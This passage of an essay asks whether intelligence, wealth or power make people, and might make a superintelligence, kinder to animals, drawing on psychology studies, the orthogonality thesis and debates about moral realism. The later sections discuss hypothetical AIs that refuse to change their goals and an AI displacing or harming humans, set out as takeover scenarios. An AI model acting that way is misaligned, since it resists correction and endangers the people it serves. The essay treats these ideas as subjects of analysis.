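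Some legislators are trying to keep shoppers from buying cultivated meat. Italy banned it in 2023, Florida and Alabama in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas in 2025. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state's ban protected ranchers against a "global elite" that wanted people to eat meat from a petri dish. In October 2025, the European Parliament voted to reserve names such as "burger" and "steak" for products made from animals.

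These laws are a problem for the optimistic argument because they deliberately keep it expensive to avoid harming animals. Cheap substitutes threaten the livelihoods of voters, while the animals that would benefit have no say in elections. Lawmakers may not be able to keep these restrictions for long if cultivated meat becomes much cheaper than chicken. Margarine makers, for example, stopped using whale oil once vegetable oils were cheaper. The two-year bans in Indiana and Texas are due to expire in 2027.

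## Do cleverer, richer or more powerful people treat animals better?

Over the past few centuries people gained knowledge, wealth and power more or less together, so it's hard to tell from history which of them, if any, makes people kinder to animals. Comparing people or countries at a single point in time can help separate their effects. If capability brings kindness, clever people, powerful people and rich countries should treat animals better than others do.

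### Childhood IQ and vegetarianism

*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) uses a survey that has followed people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. Participants took four tests of vocabulary, reasoning and memory at age ten, and at thirty they told interviewers whether they were vegetarian. The study analysed the 8,170 people who had both an IQ score and an answer about diet.

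Of these, 366 (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian. The vegetarian men had an average childhood IQ of 106, compared with 101 for the other men, and the gap among women was about the same. The odds of being vegetarian at thirty were 1.38 times as high for every 15 extra points of childhood IQ. If 4.5% of people with an IQ of 100 are vegetarian, that implies about 6% at an IQ of 115 and 8% at 130, so more than nine in ten people with an IQ of 130 would still eat meat.

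Clever children tend to come from better-off families, but that explains little of the link between intelligence and vegetarianism, since adjusting for the parents' social class only lowered the ratio to 1.35. Adjusting for sex and the participants' own class and qualifications as well lowered it to 1.20, but that isn't necessarily the better estimate. Clever people may become vegetarian partly because they go to university and meet vegetarians there. If so, adjusting for education hides part of the effect of intelligence, though the people they met may have influenced them more than their own reasoning did.

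The diet probably didn't raise the IQ scores. Of those vegetarian at thirty whom researchers had also interviewed at sixteen, only about a third had already given up meat by then, and nearly all of that third had done so after the age of ten.

It is less clear that the vegetarians were being kind. Gale and colleagues studied whether diet helps to explain why clever children have less heart disease later in life, and people can give up meat for their health rather than for the animals. The researchers also suggest that vegetarianism may be just another preference that varies with intelligence, like the choice of newspaper. There are some signs of an ethical motive, since the vegetarians were nearly twice as likely as others to work in education and earned no more despite being better qualified.

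The benefit to animals is also uncertain, because a third of the self-described vegetarians ate fish or chicken. Anyone who had replaced beef with chicken was probably causing more animal deaths than before. The nine vegans in the sample had an average childhood IQ of 95, almost ten points below that of the other vegetarians, but nine people are too few to support any conclusion about vegans.

### Speciesism, thinking and feeling

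Psychologists have more often studied attitudes, in particular speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a Speciesism Scale to measure it. People rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, including "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and one supporting basic legal rights for chimpanzees, which is scored in reverse. Scores were stable when 333 Americans answered again four weeks later, with a correlation of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1 between their first and second scores.

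The scores also predict some behaviour. In one experiment, 99 students at a British university chose to give feedback to either a homelessness charity or a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. Those who chose the chimpanzee group had scored 2.7 on average, against 3.3 for those who chose the charity. Students who then picked beef jerky or pork crackling as a snack had scored higher than those who picked peanuts or rice crackers. These are small acts, and students who had just filled in the scale may have wanted to behave consistently with their answers.

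The researchers asked 242 Americans about their education but didn't measure IQ. Education had almost no relation to speciesism (a correlation of −0.02). People who were more willing to reconsider their beliefs scored slightly lower on speciesism (−0.17), but the two measures shared only 3% of their variation (the correlation squared). This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much people approved of some human groups dominating others.

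Empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble, had a much stronger correlation of −0.46, which accounts for 21% of the variation. So sympathy predicted people's reluctance to discount animals better than schooling or open-mindedness did. But these results all came from questionnaires, and sympathy didn't always lead people to help animals. Among the British students, those who chose the homelessness charity had more empathic concern than those who chose the chimpanzees.

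Correlations like these can't show what would happen if people thought harder about animals. An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) asked participants to think either emotionally or deliberatively about whom to help. Compared with emotional thinking, deliberation made people favour humans over animals more, but favour dogs over other animals less. Caviola and Capraro suggest that people like animals, especially dogs, but on reflection give humans a higher moral status and treat dogs, pigs, elephants and chimpanzees as roughly equal. Deliberation therefore reduced a hard-to-defend favouritism towards pets, but did not make people more willing to help pigs relative to humans.

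Favouring humans needn't be a prejudice, since a human usually has more years and more plans to lose than a pig. But adults also seem to favour humans simply for being human. In one of Caviola, Everett and Faber's experiments, 140 Americans divided money between a charity for chimpanzees and one for people with severe mental disabilities. They gave 72% of it to the people, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports that most adults put a human ahead of a chimpanzee even when told the two were equally intelligent and equally able to suffer.

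### Children and adults

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, found that children value animals more, relative to humans, than adults do. Adults are more intelligent than young children and have much more knowledge and power, so the finding suggests that none of these brings kindness to animals by itself.

They told 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers that varied from one to a hundred. The answers for one person against one animal were as follows, with everyone else unable to decide:

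| Choice | Children saving the person | Children saving the animal | Adults saving the person | Adults saving the animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person or one dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| One person or one pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

With a hundred dogs in the other boat, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults still saved the one person. (Wilks et al. write in their summary that "almost all" adults did so, which is an exaggeration in the case of dogs.)

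The children rated the animals' intelligence and capacity to suffer about as highly as the adults did, so they weren't just overestimating dogs. The pattern also remained after the researchers left out children who seemed to pick whichever boat held more things. In a second experiment, 61 other children and 64 adults guessed what a man who always does the right thing would do. The gap between children and adults was similar, so the children were expressing a view about right and wrong, not only a fondness for dogs.

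Animals and humans still differ in intelligence, and children might care less about that than adults do. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by using a story in which magical snow made some monkeys and some people very clever and others much less so. In both the United States and Spain, adults favoured a clever person over an equally clever monkey more strongly than children did. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children on average chose to save the monkey, while adults slightly favoured saving the person.

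When Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys, though, the difference between children and adults was too small to be statistically significant, partly because the adults were much more willing to save five monkeys than to save one.

Wilks et al. suggest that people learn during adolescence that humans are morally special, as they find out how their society uses animals. The absence of any trend between the ages of five and nine fits this later change. Researchers have also found that Polish children favour humans less than Polish adults do. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that British children aged nine to eleven are less accepting of eating animals than adults are, and more likely to class farm animals as pets. But all these countries are Western, and the American children came mainly from cities, where few would have seen an animal slaughtered.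 Studying children who grow up on farms, or in largely vegetarian communities, would test the explanation better.

These are also attitudes, not conduct. A child who says they would save a hundred dogs may still pull a cat's tail, and young children mostly eat whatever meat their parents serve.

The comparison suggests that cleverer and better-informed people can absorb their culture's view of animals without correcting it. It doesn't show that intelligence makes people care less about animals, because growing up changes much more than intelligence. AI models, which learn largely from what adults have written, show a similar bias. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports no clear improvement in more capable models.

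### Does power reduce compassion?

The research on power concerns how people respond to other people, not to animals. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), participants told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion as they listened. This is a correlation, so people who are less moved by others' troubles may find it easier to gain power.

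To test whether power is the cause, psychologists try to make randomly chosen people feel powerful, usually by having them write about a time when they had power over somebody. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that this made people worse at taking another person's point of view. In the best-known test, participants drew a capital E on their foreheads, and those who felt powerful more often drew it so it looked backwards to anyone facing them.

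Later attempts to reproduce such results have failed. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work. That attempt, made in 2016 by a large project called Many Labs 3, found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Another entry, FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, covers a 2011 study of empathic concern. The replication found no significant difference between the 136 people in the powerful condition and the 129 in the powerless condition.

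The writing exercise may not make anyone feel powerful, so these failures don't prove that power is harmless. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that standard exercises of this kind didn't significantly change people's sense of power in the first two of its three studies. An experiment that doesn't change people's sense of power can't test what power does, so this problem weakens the original findings as much as the failed replications.

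Some newer work still supports the original idea. In *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, Luo and Schnall (2023) report five studies in which powerful participants had less empathy for people in pain. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a published replication would.

Giving people actual power seems a better method. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues ran games for real money in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole poorer. They did this more often when the researchers had given them more followers or a wider choice of actions. Because the researchers assigned the power, it probably caused the difference. But it may have made selfishness easier without making the leaders less compassionate. In the terms of the earlier model, power may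 have raised the cost of being kind without changing the weight they gave to other people.

People in farming communities have more direct control over animals than city people do, so the two groups offer a rough comparison. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research in rich countries, reports that country people know more about farming than city people but are less concerned about farm animals' welfare. Power may not be the reason. Many country people depend on farming for a living, and some may have good grounds for thinking that a practice that shocks city people does little harm. Still, the finding doesn't fit well with the idea that people become more concerned as they learn more about how animals live.

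### Wealth, meat and the law

Comparisons between individuals don't support McCluskey's impression in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* that wealth makes people treat animals slightly better. The British vegetarians earned about the same as everyone else. In the sample of 242 Americans, richer people scored slightly higher on speciesism, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

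Whether richer countries treat animals better depends on what one measures. People in rich countries eat far more meat. The average American eats more than 100 kilograms a year, while the average Indian or Ethiopian eats less than 10. Income is very probably a cause, since people who could hardly afford meat buy more as they get richer. In China, consumption per person has risen more than tenfold since 1961. The low figures in poor countries are therefore weak evidence of kindness, although religion also keeps meat-eating down in India.

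In 2014 Liesbet Vranken and colleagues found that meat consumption levels off, and may fall, once countries become rich enough. German consumption, for example, fell from about 61 kilograms per person in 2018 to 52 in 2022, mostly because people ate less pork. But these figures measure weight, so a switch to chicken could still mean more animals killed.

Rich countries look better when judged by their laws. The campaign group World Animal Protection graded 50 countries' animal protection laws from A to G in 2020. No country got an A, and the six with a B were all wealthy and European. But wealth didn't guarantee a good grade, since the United States got a D and Japan an E, while India got a C.

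Laws are better evidence of what a society says it values than of how its animals live. Denmark was among the six countries with a B, yet its farmers produce around 30 million pigs a year, about five for each inhabitant. *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* notes that earlier research on economic development mostly tried to explain animals' welfare, not the policies that protect them. A finding about one may not apply to the other.

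### The animal welfare Kuznets curve

One hypothesis would explain why rich countries both eat more meat and have better animal welfare laws. In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and other economists later applied the idea to pollution. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, extended it to animals. At first, growth lets more people buy meat and lets farmers build large indoor farms. Later, people have as much meat as they want, and some will pay for better treatment. Harm to animals would therefore rise and then fall.

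A country that has passed the peak may still be doing a lot of harm. If people in a poor country eat three animals each a year and every animal suffers 10 units of harm, each person causes 30 units. If they grow richer and eat twelve animals each, that rises to 120. Reforms that then cut each animal's suffering to 7 units would lower it to 84. The hypothesis would be correct about this country, but each person would still cause nearly three times as much harm as when the country was poor.

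The evidence for the curve is mixed. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarises research that found little sign of it, except perhaps for companion animals. Among high-income European countries, the richer ones experimented on more animals, although the number of cats and dogs used seemed to level off in the very richest. Income equality predicted how animals were treated better than income did. Rich countries with more equal incomes ate less meat and had stricter rules.

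Equality may not be the cause either. The most equal rich countries, such as those in Scandinavia, also differ from the rest in their politics and farming traditions. The link between equality and strict rules didn't appear among American states. That is some evidence against equality simply causing strict rules, though the states share a national government that sets some of the rules.

The Voiceless Animal Cruelty Index gives the hypothesis more support. Voiceless' *VACI and its relationship to wealth freedom and social equality* describes the index, which combines the number of farm animals a country kills, the number its people eat and the quality of its laws. Later research using the index found that harm rises with income and then falls, with the turning point at an income some countries have already reached. It also found that, among the 16 richest countries, people ate more animals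 where incomes were more unequal. Voiceless acknowledges that the weights given to different animals and to the three parts of the index are matters of judgement. A country whose people can't afford meat will also do well on two of the three parts, whether or not anyone there cares about animals.

The use of cages for hens follows a similar pattern. According to *Cage-free egg production and real gross domestic product per capita*, the share of commercial eggs that come from cage-free hens falls with income among lower-middle-income countries and rises with income among high-income ones. There is no clear trend among the countries in between. The higher shares in the poorest and richest of these countries probably have different causes. Cages cost money, so farmers in the poorest ones may keep hens without them because they haven't yet bought any. In rich countries, campaigns and laws have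 made farmers remove the cages. Only this removal could count as kindness, and it needed organised pressure as well as wealth.

The measure also leaves out the number of hens. If a country doubles its flock while the cage-free share rises from 20% to 50%, the number of caged hens still grows by a quarter.

Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer* compares meat production with other problems of industrial growth, such as pollution, that affluence and political pressure eventually reduced. The comparison with pollution is imperfect because people who demanded cleaner city air were protecting their own health, and many of them could vote, whereas farm animals depend on people's concern for them. The pattern of decline with affluence also fits local air pollution better than carbon dioxide, much of whose harm falls on people in other countries and people not yet born.

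## Would a more intelligent mind reason its way to kindness?

In the British survey, clever children were somewhat more likely to become vegetarians, but the great majority still ate meat. But a superintelligence would reason far better than anyone in that survey, and some scientists and philosophers expect good enough reasoning to lead to good values. The main argument against this view is the orthogonality thesis.

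### Why a mind would keep the goals it has

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under this thesis, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

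A more intelligent mind would have to judge any new goal by some standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. This is a reason to doubt that it would eventually notice its goal is pointless and choose a better one. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrate this with an imagined AI whose single overriding goal is to make tiny titanium cubes, in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

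Suppose the AI expects to make a billion cubes if it keeps this goal, but only a thousand if it rewrites itself to care about friendship and justice. Judged by the number of cubes, the rewrite would be a disaster, so the AI doesn't do it. If it then becomes ten times better at making cubes, the rewrite would cost it about ten times as many. In general, a mind with goal U will switch to goal V only if

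E(U | pursue V) > E(U | pursue U)

where E(U | pursue V) is how much of U it expects to get if it pursues V from then on. This is rarely true, since the usual way to get more of something is to keep trying to get it.

Dung gives the example of a player who wants their football team to win. If the player's goal changed, they might join the opposing team, so the change would be bad by the standard of their current goal. Dung adds that the argument doesn't require a superintelligence to be ignorant of ethics. It could know which goal was morally right and be able to reconsider its own, but still have no reason to switch.

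Bostrom allows that an AI might sometimes change its own goals. If trading partners could inspect those goals, it might make itself want to keep its promises so that they would deal with it. That would protect humans only while the AI had something to gain from them. An AI might also change because it already wanted to become more compassionate, but then somebody must have given it a fairly good goal to begin with. Or it might save storage by deleting a part of its goals that rarely made a difference, which could be its concern for weaker beings.

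The orthogonality thesis claims only that highly intelligent minds with strange or unkind goals are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defends a stronger form, in which pursuing a strange goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. For example, if an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them. But *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* complains that people worried about AI tend to slide from claiming that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible to claiming that it's likely. The complaint is fair. The possibility of such a mind shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but its likelihood depends on how companies train their AIs.

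### Is human kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but call this "a contingent fact about us". Many people want to be better than they are. An AI might also want to change what it wants, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to change in a direction as odd as its original wants, so it wouldn't come to resemble a maturing human.

*Human Values Are Contingent* offers a guess about how people came to be kind. Our ancestors needed to predict one another's behaviour, and because their brains were much alike, the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. Imagining someone else's pain also affects people's own feelings, so they wince when they see somebody drop a rock on his toe. An AI has no human body and doesn't start out with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

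They think culture mattered too. In their view, the belief that all people are equal before God because he made them helped to end slavery, and people might not have come to oppose it without a religion like this.

The biological part of this account is speculative, as they admit, but it does explain why someone can know about another's pain and also be upset by it. The cultural part seems too pessimistic. In China, Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC. In India, the Buddhist emperor Ashoka announced in a carved edict in the third century BC that his kitchens, which had once killed vast numbers of animals, now killed only two peacocks and a deer each day. Christians owned slaves for most of their religion's history. So people have reached universal concern from different traditions, and they can also hold a belief that implies it for centuries without acting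 on it. But all of these people had human brains, so this history can't show that an AI would reach universal concern too.

### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the best-known objection to the orthogonality thesis while working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he argues that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't regard education as a way of making people morally better. Education would only help people get what they already wanted, so it would be best to educate people with good values and keep everyone else ignorant. Aaronson finds this unbelievable. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

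A superintelligence that set out to deceive humans would have to understand moral philosophy better than any of them. Aaronson concedes that it could never use that understanding to question its goal of making paperclips, but thinks that keeping intelligence and goals so far apart would take some effort. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" rather than in orthogonality.

He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. The war is a poor test because the Soviet Union, which inflicted most of Germany's military losses, had recently starved and shot millions of its own citizens.

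His point about education is stronger, but it's compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Education can change people's behaviour by correcting their factual beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares mention leaded petrol, which legislators of different politics agreed to restrict once it became clear that it damaged children's brains, because none of them wanted that harm. Education can also show people that their principles conflict, as when a slave owner believes that all men are created equal. In both cases, the new knowledge is relevant to something they already care about. A mind that cared only about cubes could learn the same facts about lead and have no reason to restrict it.

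Aaronson is more persuasive when he doubts that powerful AIs will have a single goal. ChatGPT doesn't obviously have one, and future AIs may have several, or goals that are vague or changeable. If so, an AI would have no single standard for judging changes to its values, and it would have to resolve conflicts among its goals. Reflection could then change its values a good deal. It might come to care more about humans, or discard its concern for them because that concern conflicts with everything else it values.

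### Would moral truths move a superintelligence?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, and "agony is bad, whoever feels it" is one of these truths. A superintelligence would learn that 7 is prime and that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction, although nobody can see or touch such facts. It would be strange if a mind so good at discovering abstract truths missed only the moral ones. If people who really grasp a moral truth are moved by it, a superintelligence that grasps it should be moved too.

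Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, invented a case that makes this more plausible. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Most people find this irrational, because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. A realist can add that it's equally arbitrary to ignore a pain because another person or a pig feels it.

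Bostrom replies that Parfit's man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could plan his life with great skill. Similarly, an AI could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully. Or it could grasp them and be moved by them, but have other, stronger desires.

The realist can fairly ask why an AI that reasons well about everything else would have a blind spot in ethics. One possible answer is that other mistakes cause failures that lead people to correct them. If an AI gets its mathematics wrong, the bridges it designs will fall down and its makers will retrain it. They might not correct its false moral beliefs, because an AI can hold those and still design good bridges.

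The argument also works only if two disputed views are both true. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people. If these opinions were independent, only about a quarter would hold both. The real share may well be lower, because people who think moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs can more easily explain why they motivate. Dung considers the two views together and rejects the argument. He notes that even if it succeeded, the morally best thing for a superintelligence to do might still be to bring about human extinction.

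Reasoning could also weaken an AI's kindness. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask readers to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but they would no longer have good grounds for it. Natural selection may similarly have given people their values because those values helped them reproduce, not because the values were true.

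The philosopher François Jaquet has used this reasoning against speciesism, while Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it undermines selfishness but not universal benevolence. Richard Joyce, however, uses it against all moral values, and an AI persuaded by him might lose the concern for humans that its makers gave it. Dale and Saad point out that an AI could change its values in response to such an argument even if the argument is unsound.

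### Petersen's argument from learning goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues from principles Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would probably become ethical. He starts from the fact that even a goal like making paperclips is too complicated to write down in advance. Someone has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it because all the paper has been turned into paperclips.

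The AI would therefore have to learn what its final goal is. This looks impossible, because the AI would need a standard for telling better goals from worse ones, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well a mind's aims, plans and beliefs fit together. For example, Scrooge doesn't switch goals at random when he comes to value good company over money.

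A coherent mind has to cooperate with its own future self. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about Hortense, a woman with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense doesn't care in advance about pain she will feel on a Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for that day to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

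Software can copy itself, split and change, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendants. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between an AI and its predecessors, including the people who designed it. To make its goal coherent, an AI designed to make paperclips would ask why its designers wanted them, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, and Petersen thinks an AI that tried to fit everyone's goals together would be reasoning ethically.

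He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30% and admits that the argument fails for an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly.

The weakest step is the one from an AI's descendants back to its designers. A mind can understand what its predecessor was aiming at without sharing the aim. Natural selection has no intentions, but people know that it shaped their sexual desires because those desires led to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. The last step is doubtful too. Even if an AI adopted the goals of its designers and of other people, most of them want cheap chicken. To reason its way to kindness towards chickens, the AI would also have to give weight to the goals of beings who had no part in making it.

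### Sumner, Rorty and psychopaths

Scott Sumner's argument doesn't depend on moral truths that exist independently of people. In his debate with Liron Shapira, he drew on the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral beliefs grew out of particular societies and their histories. Rorty believed that people make moral progress when they come to see more strangers as "one of us", and that novels by writers such as Charles Dickens and Richard Wright do more to bring this about than philosophical arguments.

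In Sumner's version, the danger is that alignment succeeds with bad values, whereas the usual worry is that it fails. An AI aligned with Nazi values would persecute Jews, but one that the Nazis had failed to align might come to empathise with its intended victims. Likewise, an AI that faithfully adopted the values of the average shopper today would keep factory farms running, even if our descendants came to see them as an atrocity.

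This is a good reason not to fix an AI's values permanently at those of 2026, but a much weaker reason to expect an unaligned AI to have better ones. An AI that escaped the Nazis' goals would have other goals, and few of the possible sets of goals involve caring about Jews, or about anybody. Rorty's own account adds little support for that expectation, because a novel about someone's suffering improves only readers who respond with sympathy.

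Many psychopaths seem to understand other people's suffering quite well, which suggests that understanding it is not enough to make a person care. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while the men watched films of hands hurting or caressing one another. Their brains responded less than those of a comparison group, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The men seem able to empathise, but do so less readily.

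Low intelligence doesn't seem to explain psychopaths' lack of concern for others either. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and psychopathy. The philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths reason badly in other ways. They often neglect their own long-term interests, so their indifference to others might be part of a wider failure of practical reason. If she is right, psychopaths aren't a clear example of good reasoning without kindness. But many of these failures involve planning, which a superintelligence would by definition be good at, so the lack of concern is the only part of psychopathy it could have.

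### What ethicists say about meat, and what they eat

Aaronson's claim about education is partly empirical. One commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* had never realised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and called it a hypothesis worth testing. Researchers have tested a similar hypothesis using the ethics of eating meat.

The case for counting animals' suffering is simple and has been in print since 1789, when Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In the same footnote he defended eating them, arguing that a butcher could give them a quicker death than nature would. Singer applied Bentham's point about suffering to factory farms in 1975. Since then, the number of land animals that people kill for food each year has grown nearly sixfold.

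Professors of ethics, unlike most people, have read Bentham and Singer. If good arguments make people behave better, ethicists should eat less meat than their colleagues. In early 2009 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers, and professors in other departments, and about 60% replied, according to *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009). The table combines the opinions reported in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* with the behaviour reported in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013).

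| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say that regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 59.7% | 44.7% | 19.6% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The differences in opinion were large and statistically significant, but those in behaviour weren't significant. The mismatch was greatest among female philosophers born in 1960 or later. *Meat Philosophy* reports that 81% of them called eating mammals bad, but 38% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal.

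The survey doesn't rule out that knowing the arguments has some effect. Ethicists were eight percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten a mammal, but because each group had fewer than 200 people, the true difference could be from about −2 to 18 points. Even 18 points is less than half of the 40-point difference in opinion. The professors also reported their own meals, and the question left out chicken, even though more chickens are killed for meat than any other land animal.

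Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many other measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Ethicists in 1930s Germany were also no better at staying out of the Nazi party, which counts against the idea that moral reflection protected Aaronson's great thinkers from Nazism.

### A class on eating meat

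Professors may be too settled in their habits to make a fair test. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Schwitzgebel expected a class on meat ethics to have no detectable effect on what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat.

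In one week of the 2017 courses, about half of the students read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering behind it. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a video with footage of factory farms. The other students discussed whether people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students without telling them, so the students had no reason to change what they bought to impress the researchers.

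Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They gave the meat lesson to 730 students, showed the film to only about half of them, and used mostly non-vegetarian teaching assistants. They had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who hadn't taken the classes. The table shows how many purchases of $4.99 or more, roughly the price of a meal, contained meat.

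| Study and group | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017: meat lesson | 52% | 45% |
| 2017: charity lesson | 52% | 52% |
| 2019: meat lesson with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019: meat lesson without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019: no lesson | 52% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. A single lesson reduced meat purchases by about a seventh in 2017, and the reduction seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Among students with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found only one who had clearly become vegetarian in 2017, so the decline came from many students buying slightly less meat.

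It's less clear that reasoning was the cause. The film appears to have affected purchases more than the article and discussion alone did. Among students who didn't see the film, the fall in larger purchases could easily be due to chance, though a small fall across all purchases, from 30% to 25%, just reached statistical significance. Yet the film made no difference to students' opinions. Across both groups, the share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%.

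Opinions also predicted purchases poorly. In the 2017 study, the correlation between thinking that factory-farmed meat was unethical and buying meat was −0.13, so students' opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what they bought. The researchers suggest that emotion and classmates' example may have mattered as well as argument.

Other results are less encouraging. When the researchers gave the 2017 students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, 18 students in each group bought a meal without meat, about 10% of those who used the voucher. Students who had read Singer's argument against luxuries were, if anything, less willing to give up luxuries than students who hadn't. Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) found that a lesson on meat's effects on climate and health reduced meat purchases among economics students at Occidental College from about 58% to 54%, but purchases had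 roughly returned to their earlier level by the end of the academic year.

Together, the studies suggest that moral instruction can change behaviour a little when people already care about the victims. Almost all the students already believed that suffering is bad, so Rachels only had to connect that belief to what they bought for lunch.

An optimist's best reply to the survey of ethicists is probably that people fail to act on arguments because they are weak-willed, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be. An ethicist who thinks it wrong to eat pork may still give in to temptation, whereas an AI would do whatever it had decided was best. But a strong will only makes a mind better at pursuing what it cares about, so it would make an AI kinder only if kindness was already among its goals.

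In the earlier model, someone avoids a harm only when w × h > c. A student who gives a pig's interests a weight (w) of 0.01 may change her lunch order when she learns that the harm (h) is larger than she thought. If w is zero, w × h is zero however large h is. A superintelligence that gave no weight to the interests of pigs or people could therefore know exactly how much they suffer without that knowledge changing what it did.

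## Is AI's position towards humans like ours towards animals?

People who compare humans living under a superintelligence to animals living under humans usually have one kind of animal in mind. Harari writes mostly about farm animals, Russell about gorillas and Musk about pet Labradors. The news anchor who interviewed Soares thought of the ants in her kitchen. These animals have fared very differently, so the comparison predicts little unless it specifies which of them humans would resemble.

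In an 1863 newspaper article that Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that humans would become to machines what "the horse and the dog are to man". Butler found this fairly comforting, because he thought people treated both animals kindly. Within a century, tractors had replaced most farm horses in America, though dogs there were doing well.

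| Relation | What happened to the animals | What decided it | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmed animals | Numbers rose enormously, often in bad conditions | People wanted cheap meat, eggs and milk | An AI keeps humans for something they produce |
| Working horses | US numbers fell 87% from 1920 to 1958 | Engines did the same work for less | AI does people's jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive |
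| Wild mammals | Total weight has more than halved since the 1850s | People wanted the land, and hunted some species | An AI's industry takes over land and energy that humans need |
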